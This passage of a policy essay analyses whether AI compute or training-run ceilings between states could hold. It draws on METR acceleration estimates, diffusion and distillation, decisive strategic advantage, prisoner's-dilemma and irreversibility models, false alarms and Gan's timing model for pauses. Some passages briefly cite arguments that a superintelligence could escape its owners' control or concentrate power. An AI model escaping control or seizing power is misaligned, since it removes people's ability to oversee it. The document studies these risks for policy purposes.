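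Cotra works backward from METR's estimate. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the factor needed today at about ten, with much uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

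These numbers are evidence for both sides. If they are right, AI has already made researchers about ten times as productive, far more than most people had expected, but has only doubled the pace of progress. Cotra emphasizes the gain in productivity and expects it to keep rising as models improve. According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

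Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If a developer doubles both labour and R&D compute, progress doubles. If it increases labour alone, it needs about 3.5 times as much labour to double progress. Once Tadepalli counts the additional R&D compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 percent to below half. METR's finding that training compute does not explain the acceleration doesn't settle this, because Tadepalli is counting the chips that researchers use to test ideas.

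The formula also gives a rough condition for compounding. If 0.55 replaces λ in Jones's equation and compute stays fixed, *b* is 0.55 − β, so a lead grows only if β is below 0.55. If research depends more on experiments, the 0.55 becomes smaller, and the gain is more easily canceled as new ideas become harder to find.

*Why America Wins*, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers AI systems that multiply a country's research talent by 1,000, with each system as productive as the best human researchers. In its model, progress speeds up by a factor of only 25 because compute stays constant. Greenblatt's exponent would give about 45. In either case, most of the additional labour would be wasted for lack of compute, but a 25-fold speed-up would still fit two years of progress into a month. A lead could therefore grow very fast for a while despite a severe compute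 bottleneck.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's report shows that greater capability adds much more research labour than he had believed. On the second step, he argues that a twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which predict that extra labour makes little difference unless compute keeps pace. The speed-up does not rule out a bottleneck that takes effect later, which he had always found more plausible.

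Tadepalli's article, published two weeks after Davidson's, weakens this argument. If Anthropic greatly increased its R&D compute during the same period, then compute did keep pace to some extent, and the twofold speed-up is weaker evidence of what labour can do alone. Better figures on how Anthropic divided its chips between training and experiments would help greatly to settle the dispute, but the company keeps much of this information confidential.

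Davidson also raises the possibility that some algorithms only show their value in very large training runs. If much of the progress is of this kind, a developer that can't increase the size of its runs will find fewer such algorithms, however many AI researchers it has. A ceiling on training runs would then slow compounding as well as limit the models, at least for a violator that really had gone back below the ceiling. METR found no bottlenecks, which is some evidence against this possibility.

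Some evidence suggests that AI progress is not accelerating. IFP noted in August that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent speed-up, and acknowledged that even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. This could happen if ideas get harder to find about as fast as AI supplies new labour. Mowshowitz replies that the acceleration shows up only when the data includes models that companies use internally but have not released. That is plausible, but it also means that outsiders can't check the most important data.

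Davidson concludes that the question "still could go either way". He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without compounding. AI is probably speeding up AI research already, but no one has yet proven that the acceleration would feed on itself with compute held fixed. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors rules that restrict R&D compute. A cap on the largest training run would still let a violator use its remaining chips for experiments, and chips stockpiled during a pause would ease the compute bottleneck further.

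### How followers catch up

The growth law leaves out diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from leaders to followers. A small addition gives a rough test of which force is stronger. Let *g* be the current monthly growth rate, and let *d* be the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, with the gap measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. For a small gap, compounding adds about *b* × *g* of the gap each month, so

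the lead shrinks if d > b × g.

With *b* = 1 and growth of 5 percent a month, a follower catches up if copying closes more than 5 percent of the gap each month. But the growth rate *g* rises with capability. Three months before *T*, growth is 33 percent a month, and copying would have to close a third of the gap each month just to stop it from widening. If *b* is 0 or below, any amount of copying is enough for the follower to catch up.

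Those who are behind can copy the leader in many ways. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares AI with the rapid growth of Japan and China in the twentieth century, when both adopted technologies that richer countries had already worked out. The essay says that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to reproduce just by announcing its o1 model. The announcement included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more compute to answer, so competitors knew which approach was worth trying.

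The AI Futures Project similarly argues that all the big companies in both countries were within about a year of each other in 2025 because they learn from each other's papers, from talking to each other's models, and from researchers who change jobs. A government could make this harder, for instance by moving researchers to a guarded base and taking away their phones, but many would quit and the leader's own progress would slow.

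The AI Futures Project's scenario has China three to six months behind the United States through 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, American models' time horizons would be 1.8 to 3.2 times as long as Chinese models'. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the leading American ones.

Two states on the same curve stay the same number of months apart whatever *b* is, so a steady gap in months does not show that a lead is harmless. It is some evidence of diffusion, though, because the two countries have unequal resources. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. A country with a fifth of its rival's chips and nothing to copy would presumably fall further behind each year. The steady gap may partly reflect how each country divides its chips among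 companies, since a single project can use only the chips it has, but copying is probably a large part of the explanation.

Distillation is the most disputed form of copying. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. An unnamed US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to a Reuters report from November, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. All these statements come from interested parties, and none includes a measurement of how many months distillation has taken off the gap. The American government does treat it as important, though, and IFP recommends that several agencies help companies counter it.

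Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so followers can learn from a model the leader sells to the world but not from one it trained in secret and uses only internally. The secret model is the case that matters most for a reciprocal limit. Rivals would then lose the method that may have done most to keep China close to the United States, and would have to rely on spies, hackers and defectors.

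Spying and hacking may become less effective too. A comment on the online forum LessWrong, under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks will fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human will hold the important secrets and a human spy can't join a staff of AI systems. The writer also expects a state that is deeper into rapid AI progress to be much harder to hack. The argument assumes that the leader's AI systems are loyal and its computers secure. It also describes a later stage than today's, since METR was still able to interview researchers about what they knew.

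Stealing a model's weights would close the gap in model quality in one step, but not the gap in how many copies each side can run. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might not be competitive even with the same models, because it has less compute to run them on.

The leader may also choose to let its lead shrink. Forethought argues that AI labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are in other countries. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and foreign manufacturers would build the resulting machines on their own soil. Preventing this would take a large government effort and make the leading country poorer in the short run. A violator has another reason to hold back, because it may halt its programme under pressure and give its rivals time to catch up. Forethought says diffusion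 is the part of its argument it is least sure of.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

A lead can widen without giving the leader control over others. Forethought uses the definition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". AI might provide one by two main routes, military and economic.

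Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a small lead could compound rapidly once a state has automated AI research. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects, build up its economy and industry, and eventually develop weapons its rivals could not defend against. Delaney stresses that the outcome depends on the size of the gap rather than on any single threshold, so a state that reaches superintelligence a week before its rival does not automatically win.

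Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt this. To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would have to disable nearly all of its weapons before it noticed and fired. Delaney argues that this would be very hard, possibly even for an early superintelligence. A state can keep the computers that command its nuclear forces physically separate from other networks, so a cyberattack can't reach them. Delaney also considers an attack by tiny AI-guided drones that would block missile launchers with small explosions, and judges it unlikely to succeed completely. Dozens of warheads might survive, and the victim would probably use them.

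This argument seems strong for a lead of a few months. The leader would have to invent the necessary weapons, build them in large numbers and deploy them near every launcher, and much of that work takes factories and time. With *b* = 1, the ratio between the two sides' capabilities can go from 1.2 to 3 in nine months, but three times the capability in software falls far short of the ability to find and destroy every missile. The argument is weaker if the lead lasts for years, because the leader could then use it to build up industry and weapons. It also doesn't apply to harm that doesn't threaten a state's survival, such as theft of secrets or attacks on its computer networks, because few governments would start a nuclear war over those.

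Forethought suggests that a country could outgrow the rest of the world economically, without attacking anyone or involving nuclear weapons. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. But if AI makes growth accelerate with the size of the economy (the case *b* = 1), the larger economy grows faster and might eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. The essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

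Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. A country with 25 percent of world output can't outgrow the others if they trade with each other and have the same technology, because together they are the larger economy. The leader would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible for the United States, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Economic output would have to double every couple of years for this to work, so a breach that gave one side a lead of a few months would be only the start of a long process.

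States may act on what they expect, even if they turn out to be wrong. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This is one researcher's judgement, and Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. But a government that held this belief would be reluctant to accept a response that took several months to restore the balance.

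Delaney also argues that a state with a decisive advantage could be almost certain of getting its way and still suffer serious harm. If part of China's arsenal survived, an American government that tried to use its advantage would put its own cities at risk.

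## Why answering in kind can fail to deter or to restore balance

A matched response is meant to deter a breach by making it unprofitable and, if one happens anyway, to put the two sides level again. Game theorists have a standard model of how replies in kind deter cheating, and a small change to it shows how they can fail when the cheater keeps its gain.

### Tit-for-tat

The model is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states decide separately whether to keep a limit or break it. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row, with the conventional letter for each outcome.

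| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Break the limit | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, each state scores higher by breaking the limit, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore break it and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had kept to it.

If the states expect to meet again, each can answer a breach in a later round. Under tit-for-tat, a state keeps the limit in the first round and then copies what the other side did in the previous round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this rule famous around 1980, when it won two computer tournaments. It is very close to a matched response, because the reply equals the breach and stops one round after the breach stops.

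Whether tit-for-tat deters cheating depends on how much a state cares about later rounds. Let *d* be the value today of one point in the next round. If *d* is 0.9, a point two rounds from now is worth 0.81 today.

Against a rival that plays tit-for-tat, a state that always keeps the limit gets R/(1 − d) in total. A state that breaks it in every round gets 5 once and 1 from then on, or T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the limit is at least as good if

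d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

A state could also break the limit once, accept one round of punishment and return to compliance. Over those two rounds it gets T + dS instead of R + dR, and afterwards nothing has changed. This doesn't pay if

d ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

At *d* = 0.9, the violator gains 2 points immediately from the single breach and loses 2.7 in the next round. The net loss is 0.7, so tit-for-tat deters the breach.

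### A gain that outlives the punishment

That calculation assumes that everything is back to normal from the third round on. Suppose instead that the violator keeps its forbidden model, and that the model is worth an extra *g* points in every round from the third on. Those extra points have a total value today of gd²/(1 − d), so the breach pays if

g > (1 − d)[d(R − S) − (T − R)]/d².

At *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.07/0.81, or about 0.086. That is less than 3 percent of the 3 points a state gets from mutual compliance, so a very small lasting advantage is enough to offset the punishment.

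Greater patience doesn't solve this. The threshold peaks at 0.125 when *d* = 0.8, then falls to 0.047 at *d* = 0.95 and about 0.01 at *d* = 0.99. In the standard model, patient states are the easiest to deter because they care about later punishment. Here the punishment lasts one round and the gain lasts forever, so a very patient state has more reason to cheat.

The result depends heavily on how long the gain lasts. At *d* = 0.9, if diffusion removes a tenth of the gain each round, *g* has to start above 0.16 for the breach to be worthwhile. If diffusion removes half, the threshold rises to 0.48. If the gain instead compounds at 5 percent a round, the threshold falls to 0.048. If it grows by more than about 11 percent a round indefinitely, it outpaces the discounting, and any initial gain, however small, makes the breach worthwhile.

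The responding state could restore deterrence by punishing for longer. Suppose it breaks the limit for several rounds while the violator complies.

| Rounds of punishment | Breach pays at d = 0.9 if g exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.12 |

A harsher punishment has a similar effect. If the violator's payoff in a single round of punishment were −5 instead of 0, the threshold would be 0.64. Deterrence is therefore still possible in this model, but only if the reply is longer or more painful than the breach. The responding state also earns 5 points in each punishment round, which gives it a motive to find reasons to continue punishing.

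The payoffs are invented, and nobody knows what *g* would be for a real training run. But in the model, even a small *g* is enough for retaliation to fail when it is limited to the size and duration of the breach.

### When the reply is carried out

If deterrence fails and the second state trains its own model in reply, that reply may be too small to restore balance because the violator's lead has grown in the meantime. In the earlier example, where a lead of three months' work grew to nine within half a year, a rival that spent that time matching the original breach would still be six months' work behind. The rival could instead aim for where the violator will be by then, but that would mean exceeding the ceiling by more than the violator did, based on a forecast. The violator would probably call this escalation, and would be right if the breaches are measured in FLOP.

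A reply of the right size may still outlast the breach. When the violator returns to compliance, the second state is supposed to return too, but it can't prove that it has deleted its new model. Under the payoffs in the table, a violator that complies while its rival stays above the limit gets 0 in every round, while one that keeps breaking the limit gets 1. The violator therefore has no reason to stop if it expects the reply to be permanent, and the second state can't promise to end a reply that it can't reverse.

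Even reversible retaliation can prolong a dispute. If the violator also plays tit-for-tat, it will treat the punishment as a new breach and retaliate. The two states then take turns breaking the limit, each getting 5 in one round and 0 in the next. Without discounting, each averages 2.5 per round, compared with 3 under mutual compliance.

Finally, the reply may restore the balance but leave both states with the more dangerous systems that the limit was meant to prevent. That is a success if parity was the only aim, but governments might also want a limit because they fear that someone will steal a very capable model, that its owner will misuse it, or that nobody will be able to control it. A second such model does not reduce those risks and can add to them. If thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one owner, a second owner raises the chance of at least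 one theft to almost 4 percent.

This danger also affects whether the threat to match a breach is believable. Let *h* be the amount by which each state's payoff falls in every later round if both have such models. Suppose that an unanswered breach lowers the rival's payoff by as much as it raises the violator's, *g*. Leaving aside the round of the reply, the rival then receives 3 − *g* per round if it does nothing and 3 − *h* if it matches.

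If *h* is smaller than *g*, the rival will match, leaving both sides with 3 − *h*. The violator can foresee this and would not benefit from the breach. If *h* is larger than *g*, matching would hurt the rival more than staying slightly behind, so the violator may expect it not to match. A threat to match is therefore most believable when a breach brings a big advantage and little danger, and least believable when the technology is very dangerous and the advantage is modest. Governments would particularly want a limit to hold in the second case.

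### False alarms

All this assumes that the breach was real. Suppose instead that both states comply perfectly for five years and each reviews the other's conduct every quarter, for a total of 40 reviews. If each review has a 5 percent chance of finding a breach that never happened, the two states can expect two false alarms.

If every false alarm leads to an irreversible reply, an average of two permanent steps above the limit will have accumulated by the end of the agreement's fifth year, even though neither side intended to cheat. If each reply instead ends after one quarter, the same number of false alarms leaves an average of only 0.1 replies in force at any time.

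The two states would have a 13 percent chance of getting through all 40 reviews without a false alarm. For a 90 percent chance, the error rate would have to be about 0.26 percent, or one review in 380.

Even if inspectors have a low error rate, most of the breaches they report can be false when real breaches are rare. Suppose one review in 100 covers a quarter with a real breach, and inspectors detect 80 percent of these breaches but wrongly report one in 5 percent of the other reviews. In 100 reviews, they will report on average about 0.8 real breaches and 5 false ones. A state that answered every report with an irreversible step would be wrong about six times in seven.

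The states could agree to respond only after two positive findings in a row. If the errors are independent, this cuts the expected number of mistaken replies over five years from two to about 0.1. But they might well not be, because a data centre that looks suspicious in March for an innocent reason will probably still look suspicious in June. Waiting also gives a real violator another quarter, and inspectors who catch 80 percent of breaches in one review would catch only 64 percent in two consecutive reviews.

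A mistaken reply can set off others. The accused state knows that it complied, so it sees a rival's training run above the ceiling as an unprovoked breach. If half of all such runs provoke another, two false alarms lead to an average of four runs, each with permanent capability gains.

### Threats that a state cannot take back

Irreversible action can also support restraint. Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Capital as a Commitment*, model two competing firms that add to their capacity over time and can never reduce it. More capacity means more output and lower prices, so both firms would be better off if they stopped building early. In some equilibria they do, because each expects that if it builds more, the other will resume building, and that neither could then undo the expansion.

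The model in *Entry Deterrence by Timing rather than Overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2015) has more than one equilibrium, which is a pattern of behaviour that neither firm can improve on by changing its own plans alone. In some of these equilibria, the firm with a head start builds enough capacity to deter the follower from investing.

For two states under a training ceiling, capacity corresponds to trained models, and the threat to resume building to a threat to resume training. That threat is frightening partly because the reply would be permanent. The same was true in the calculation with *h*, where a violator that expected its rival to match it foresaw only lasting harm.

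But the firms' situation differs from that of the states in several ways that favour restraint. In the model, a firm can invest only so fast, so its rival can answer an expansion while it is still small. A state that trains in secret may have a finished AI model before anyone can reply. That AI model may also help to develop its successor, whereas a factory doesn't make the next one quicker to build. The firms observe each other's capacity correctly, so they never reply to an expansion that didn't happen. If the threat fails, the firms lose profits, while two states with dangerous AI models could lose far more.

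In the equilibria with a head start, the follower holds back and accepts a permanently smaller share of the market. A government that is behind in AI would have little reason to sign an agreement on those terms.

Irreversible investment can also encourage firms to rush. In the model by Huberts and colleagues, where demand changes unpredictably, the established firm invests earlier and less than it would without a potential competitor, because investing early delays the competitor's entry. *The Dynamics of Industry Investments*, which also models two firms, finds that early in an industry's development the only equilibrium is a race to invest first. The race makes the first investment earlier and riskier than is best for society. Once both firms have capacity, they may be able to hold back from adding more.

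If states behave similarly, a training ceiling would be easier to sustain between two countries that already have comparable models than between one that has them and one that doesn't. If governments announced a ceiling a year in advance, developers would have a strong incentive to finish their largest runs before it took effect.

### Cooperation in small steps

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study a game in which two players each choose a level of cooperation that they can later raise but never lower. As in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating makes a player worse off and benefits the other. In an ordinary repeated game, a player can punish cheating by cooperating less, which Lockwood and Thomas call a stick. In their game, a player can punish only by withholding carrots, which are further increases in cooperation that the other player expected.

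The players therefore can't move to full cooperation at once, because they would have no rewards left to offer. They have to approach it gradually, and in most versions of the game they never reach it. In one example, full cooperation is 1 and *d* is 0.8. On the best path, the players begin at 0.4, rise to 0.5 and then 0.56, and slowly approach 0.8. At 0.8 they still get 96 percent of the benefit of full cooperation.

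Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, because complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once destroyed. Dismantling chips is the nearest equivalent for AI. Suppose two states each have 900,000 chips to remove. For each chip a state gives up, it loses 0.6 units and the other side gains 1, and *d* is 0.9. In the version of the game where these losses and gains per chip stay constant, each step on the best path is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, of the step before. Each state removes 300,000 chips, then 200,000, then about 133,000, and so on. A state that skips a step keeps those chips but loses the benefit of all the other side's later removals, and the step sizes make these two amounts equal. If a state lost 0.9 units or more for each chip it gave up, neither state would remove any.

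Answering in kind works for dismantling chips because dismantling is hard to undo. But a state can abandon a promise not to train above a ceiling at any time, and it can't reverse the training run that follows. In the game, the worst result of cheating is that cooperation stays at its current level. After a training breach, both states may be worse off than when they started. The second state can harm the violator somewhat by refusing to dismantle its next batch of chips, but the violator still has its model.

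The gradual approach is still useful for AI, because each step puts only a small part of the agreement at risk and the later steps give both sides a reason to continue. Chisik (1998) finds a similar pattern in trade agreements, where cooperation starts slowly and deepens as firms invest in capacity specific to one trading partner, which increases the penalty for a later breach. An AI agreement might become stronger in the same way if companies on both sides built businesses that depended on it.

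Lockwood and Thomas also study the case where players can take back a small part of their cooperation. Cheating becomes more profitable, because a cheater can now reduce its cooperation instead of only declining to increase it. Punishment becomes more severe, because the other player can do the same. When the amount of reversibility is small, the effect on punishment is larger, so the players can sustain more cooperation. In the game with constant costs and benefits, this holds for any amount. Their model leaves out false alarms, so this benefit is separate from limiting the damage false alarms cause.

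### When power shifts too fast

A state that discovers a breach may decide not to wait for a matched response. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. A peaceful division could leave both better off, but a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to respect that division later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states know the rising state's guarantee would be worthless once it became dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

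Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be divided after each side has received as much as it could secure by force. In the simplest case, war destroys a share *k* of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning increases by Δ. If both states are very patient, the declining state prefers to fight when

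Δ(1 − k) > k.

If war would destroy 10 percent of the value, an increase of more than 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 25 percent, the increase has to exceed 33 points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift in the odds is large enough.

A state that learns of a finished training run faces this choice if it expects the balance to worsen during the months it needs to match the run. A full-scale war between nuclear powers would surely destroy more than half of what they value, so under Powell's condition neither has a reason to start one. Sabotage or a limited strike on data centres would destroy far less if it stayed limited, so a much smaller shift in power could make it attractive. The larger and faster the violator's expected gain, the less likely its rival is to settle for a matched response.

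The speed of the shift matters as much as its total size. If the same change arrives in many small steps, the states can adjust their bargain after each one. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over land that gives military strength. They never fight as long as a small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. But they may fight over a strip with a mountain pass that makes those odds jump. A series of slightly better AI models is like the ordinary land, and a model that could suddenly break into a rival's military networks would be like the pass.

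The comparison with Powell's model is imperfect because both states in the model know the balance of power and can see it changing, whereas a rival may learn of a secret training run only after it has finished. It is also unclear how much a better AI model raises a country's chance of winning a war.

This kind of breakdown could happen even with better information. Powell points out that Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler in 1939 as it grew more certain about what he wanted. Accurate monitoring would reduce false alarms between states that comply, but it could confirm a government's worst fears about a state that doesn't.

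### How tempting a breach would be

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does best by cheating while its rival complies, is the wrong model for a race to superintelligence. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. On those assumptions, it argues, a state that raced would invite an attack by its rivals. If the state built superintelligence, it could lose control of a system more powerful than any army. Even a system that stayed under control would, on this account, give a few people enough power to overturn their own country's government.

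Mutual restraint is then each state's first choice, and a state races only if it thinks the other is racing. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If a state believes that its rival will comply with probability *q*, it should comply when

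10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q),

which means when *q* is at least 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough, and that the agreement would need little enforcement.

That conclusion depends on how bad it is to race alone. If the other payoffs stay the same, the required confidence rises steeply as racing alone becomes more attractive.

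| Payoff from racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to comply |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 | 100% |

Above 10, a state would rather race even if it were certain its rival would comply, so it again faces the temptation of the prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is persuasive for a government that shares their view of the danger. It is much weaker for a training run at three times a ceiling, which might produce a model that is somewhat better at finding software flaws and doesn't frighten its owners. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and they favour a treaty that covers only superintelligence. A ceiling low enough to leave a safety margin would forbid many runs that look profitable and fairly safe, and the calculation with *g* still applies to those runs. Governments may also disagree about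 the danger. Delaney's impression is that influential people in China are more skeptical about superintelligence than Americans are, which suggests that the two sides might see different payoffs.

Fear can lead a state to break an agreement even when it is not strongly tempted to. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds the superintelligence. False alarms are especially harmful here because each one lowers a state's confidence in its rival. If the state responds with a step it can't reverse, the rival has good reason to lose confidence too.

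Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not. China would also gain from an agreement that slowed the United States, because it is behind. On this view, the United States would comply in every round while China broke the limit, and tit-for-tat would not help because Washington would never have the proof it needed to respond.

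Dodge and Hochberg's historical evidence concerns the will to respond to a violation as well as the ability to detect one. The countries that had imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany knew it was violating the treaty's arms limits, they write, but did nothing that would have made it stop. A threat to match a breach fails in the same way if the responding state would be worse off matching it than falling slightly behind.

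Dodge and Hochberg disagree with Katzke and Futerman partly about *q*. They put the chance that a treaty would really limit advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero". If they are right, a state should race even with the payoffs of a trust dilemma, since *q* is below 11 percent. But they infer this from China's record on trade agreements and from German and Soviet behaviour under earlier treaties. That record is a reason to demand strong verification, but it is weak evidence of what China would do if it thought cheating might endanger its own survival.

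Their case that verification is nearly impossible is less convincing. They argue that inspectors can't count or cap computing time, weights or engineering talent, and that the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. This is a serious objection to limits on how people use a model, but a weaker one to a ceiling on large training runs, because their physical inputs are easier to monitor.

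Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal also relies on control of physical inputs. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, and to develop AI as fast as possible themselves. They acknowledge that existing export controls leak. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken both a treaty and a policy of denial, because a state could assemble a hidden cluster from smuggled chips. Under a policy of denial, China would also not have agreed to let inspectors look for the chips.

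## How much time there is to respond

A state that wants to answer a breach has to notice it, satisfy itself that the evidence is good, and get its own programme moving before the violator is too far ahead. Let *D* be the time from the start of the breach until the state detects it, ℓ the further time until its response takes effect, and *T* the time the violator needs to reach a decisive position. The response comes in time only if

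D + ℓ < T.

*T* is the response window. It is long for missiles. For AI it is uncertain, and it may shrink while both sides comply.

### How arms control handled timing

American officials have judged arms treaties by much the same standard since the 1970s. According to Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), they called a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and also wanted to detect smaller violations that called only for a political response.

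The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has a comparable rule. As *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes it, the time to detect missing material should roughly equal the time a state would need to turn it into bomb components. The IAEA cautiously assumes that the state already has the facilities, has tested the process and has built the non-nuclear parts. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that a violator has its chips, data and code ready on the day it starts. But if *D* is about as long as *T*, hardly any time is left for ℓ.

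*D* also includes the time after a sensor detects something, when analysts interpret the data and political leaders decide whether it shows a violation. Woolf calls that decision almost always a matter of judgement. Leaders who find a violation may still not respond, because they lack the military means or the political will, and better inspections can't fix that. During the Cold War, many analysts thought the United States would leave Soviet violations unanswered for one of these reasons.

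### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the timing condition to a pause in AI development. In the example, two states agree to stop improving their models but continue safety research, and the leader is six months ahead. Gan asks how long the follower would take to catch up if it secretly resumed development.

The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month, and copying from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G*. While the leader stands still, the gap therefore changes at the rate

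dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, it reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The quantity *u* is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower was making one unit of progress a month before the halt, so that a six-month lead is six units. If 0.8 of each unit came from copying and 0.2 from its own research, δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.133, and *u* is 4. The formula gives a catch-up time of ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months, compared with six months at the old pace. The follower covers 4.1 units in the first six months. By then its pace has fallen to 0.45 units a month because it has much less left to copy, so the last 1.9 units take another six months.

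The 12 months is an assumption in Gan's model. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then calculated what share of the follower's progress must come from copying for both figures to hold. The share is 94 percent with a lead of four months, 80 percent with six months, and 58 percent with eight months. Nobody has measured this share, and the evidence on how much Chinese developers' progress depends on copying is disputed.

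### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In the full version of the model, the follower's own research speeds up as its AI models improve and its compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, because companies keep installing chips to serve their customers. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so each state's research capacity doubles every year.

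If both sides keep the agreement, neither state's models improve and the gap stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has twice the research capacity it had at the beginning, and after two years, four times. In the simple formula, doubling *a* cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts it to 5.2. Gan's full model gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. If the pause went on indefinitely, the catch-up time would fall toward zero.

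A detection standard that is good enough at the start of a pause can therefore become too lax. Suppose inspectors can find a secret programme within ten months. If the follower begins cheating when the pause starts, that leaves two months to respond. If it begins in month 12, it draws level after 8.61 months, more than a month before the inspectors find out.

This differs from the shifts in power that Powell analyzed, where the rising state visibly gains on its rival. Here a government that compared only the two countries' best models would see no change for two years, even though it had lost half its time to respond. The AI Futures Project compares compute that an agreement keeps out of AI development to "dry tinder", because using that compute could make progress very fast once the agreement dissolved. The group's proposal, Plan A, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040,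 far longer than the two years in Gan's calculation.

A scheduled end to a pause limits the danger somewhat. If the leader is due to restart in three months anyway, a follower that needs six months to catch up can't do so before then.

### When a threat to restart is believable

In the model, the leader can respond only by restarting its own development. To test whether the leader would carry out this threat, Gan assigns each state a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control, which the two states share equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI, and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

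| Outcome for one state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival never answers | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

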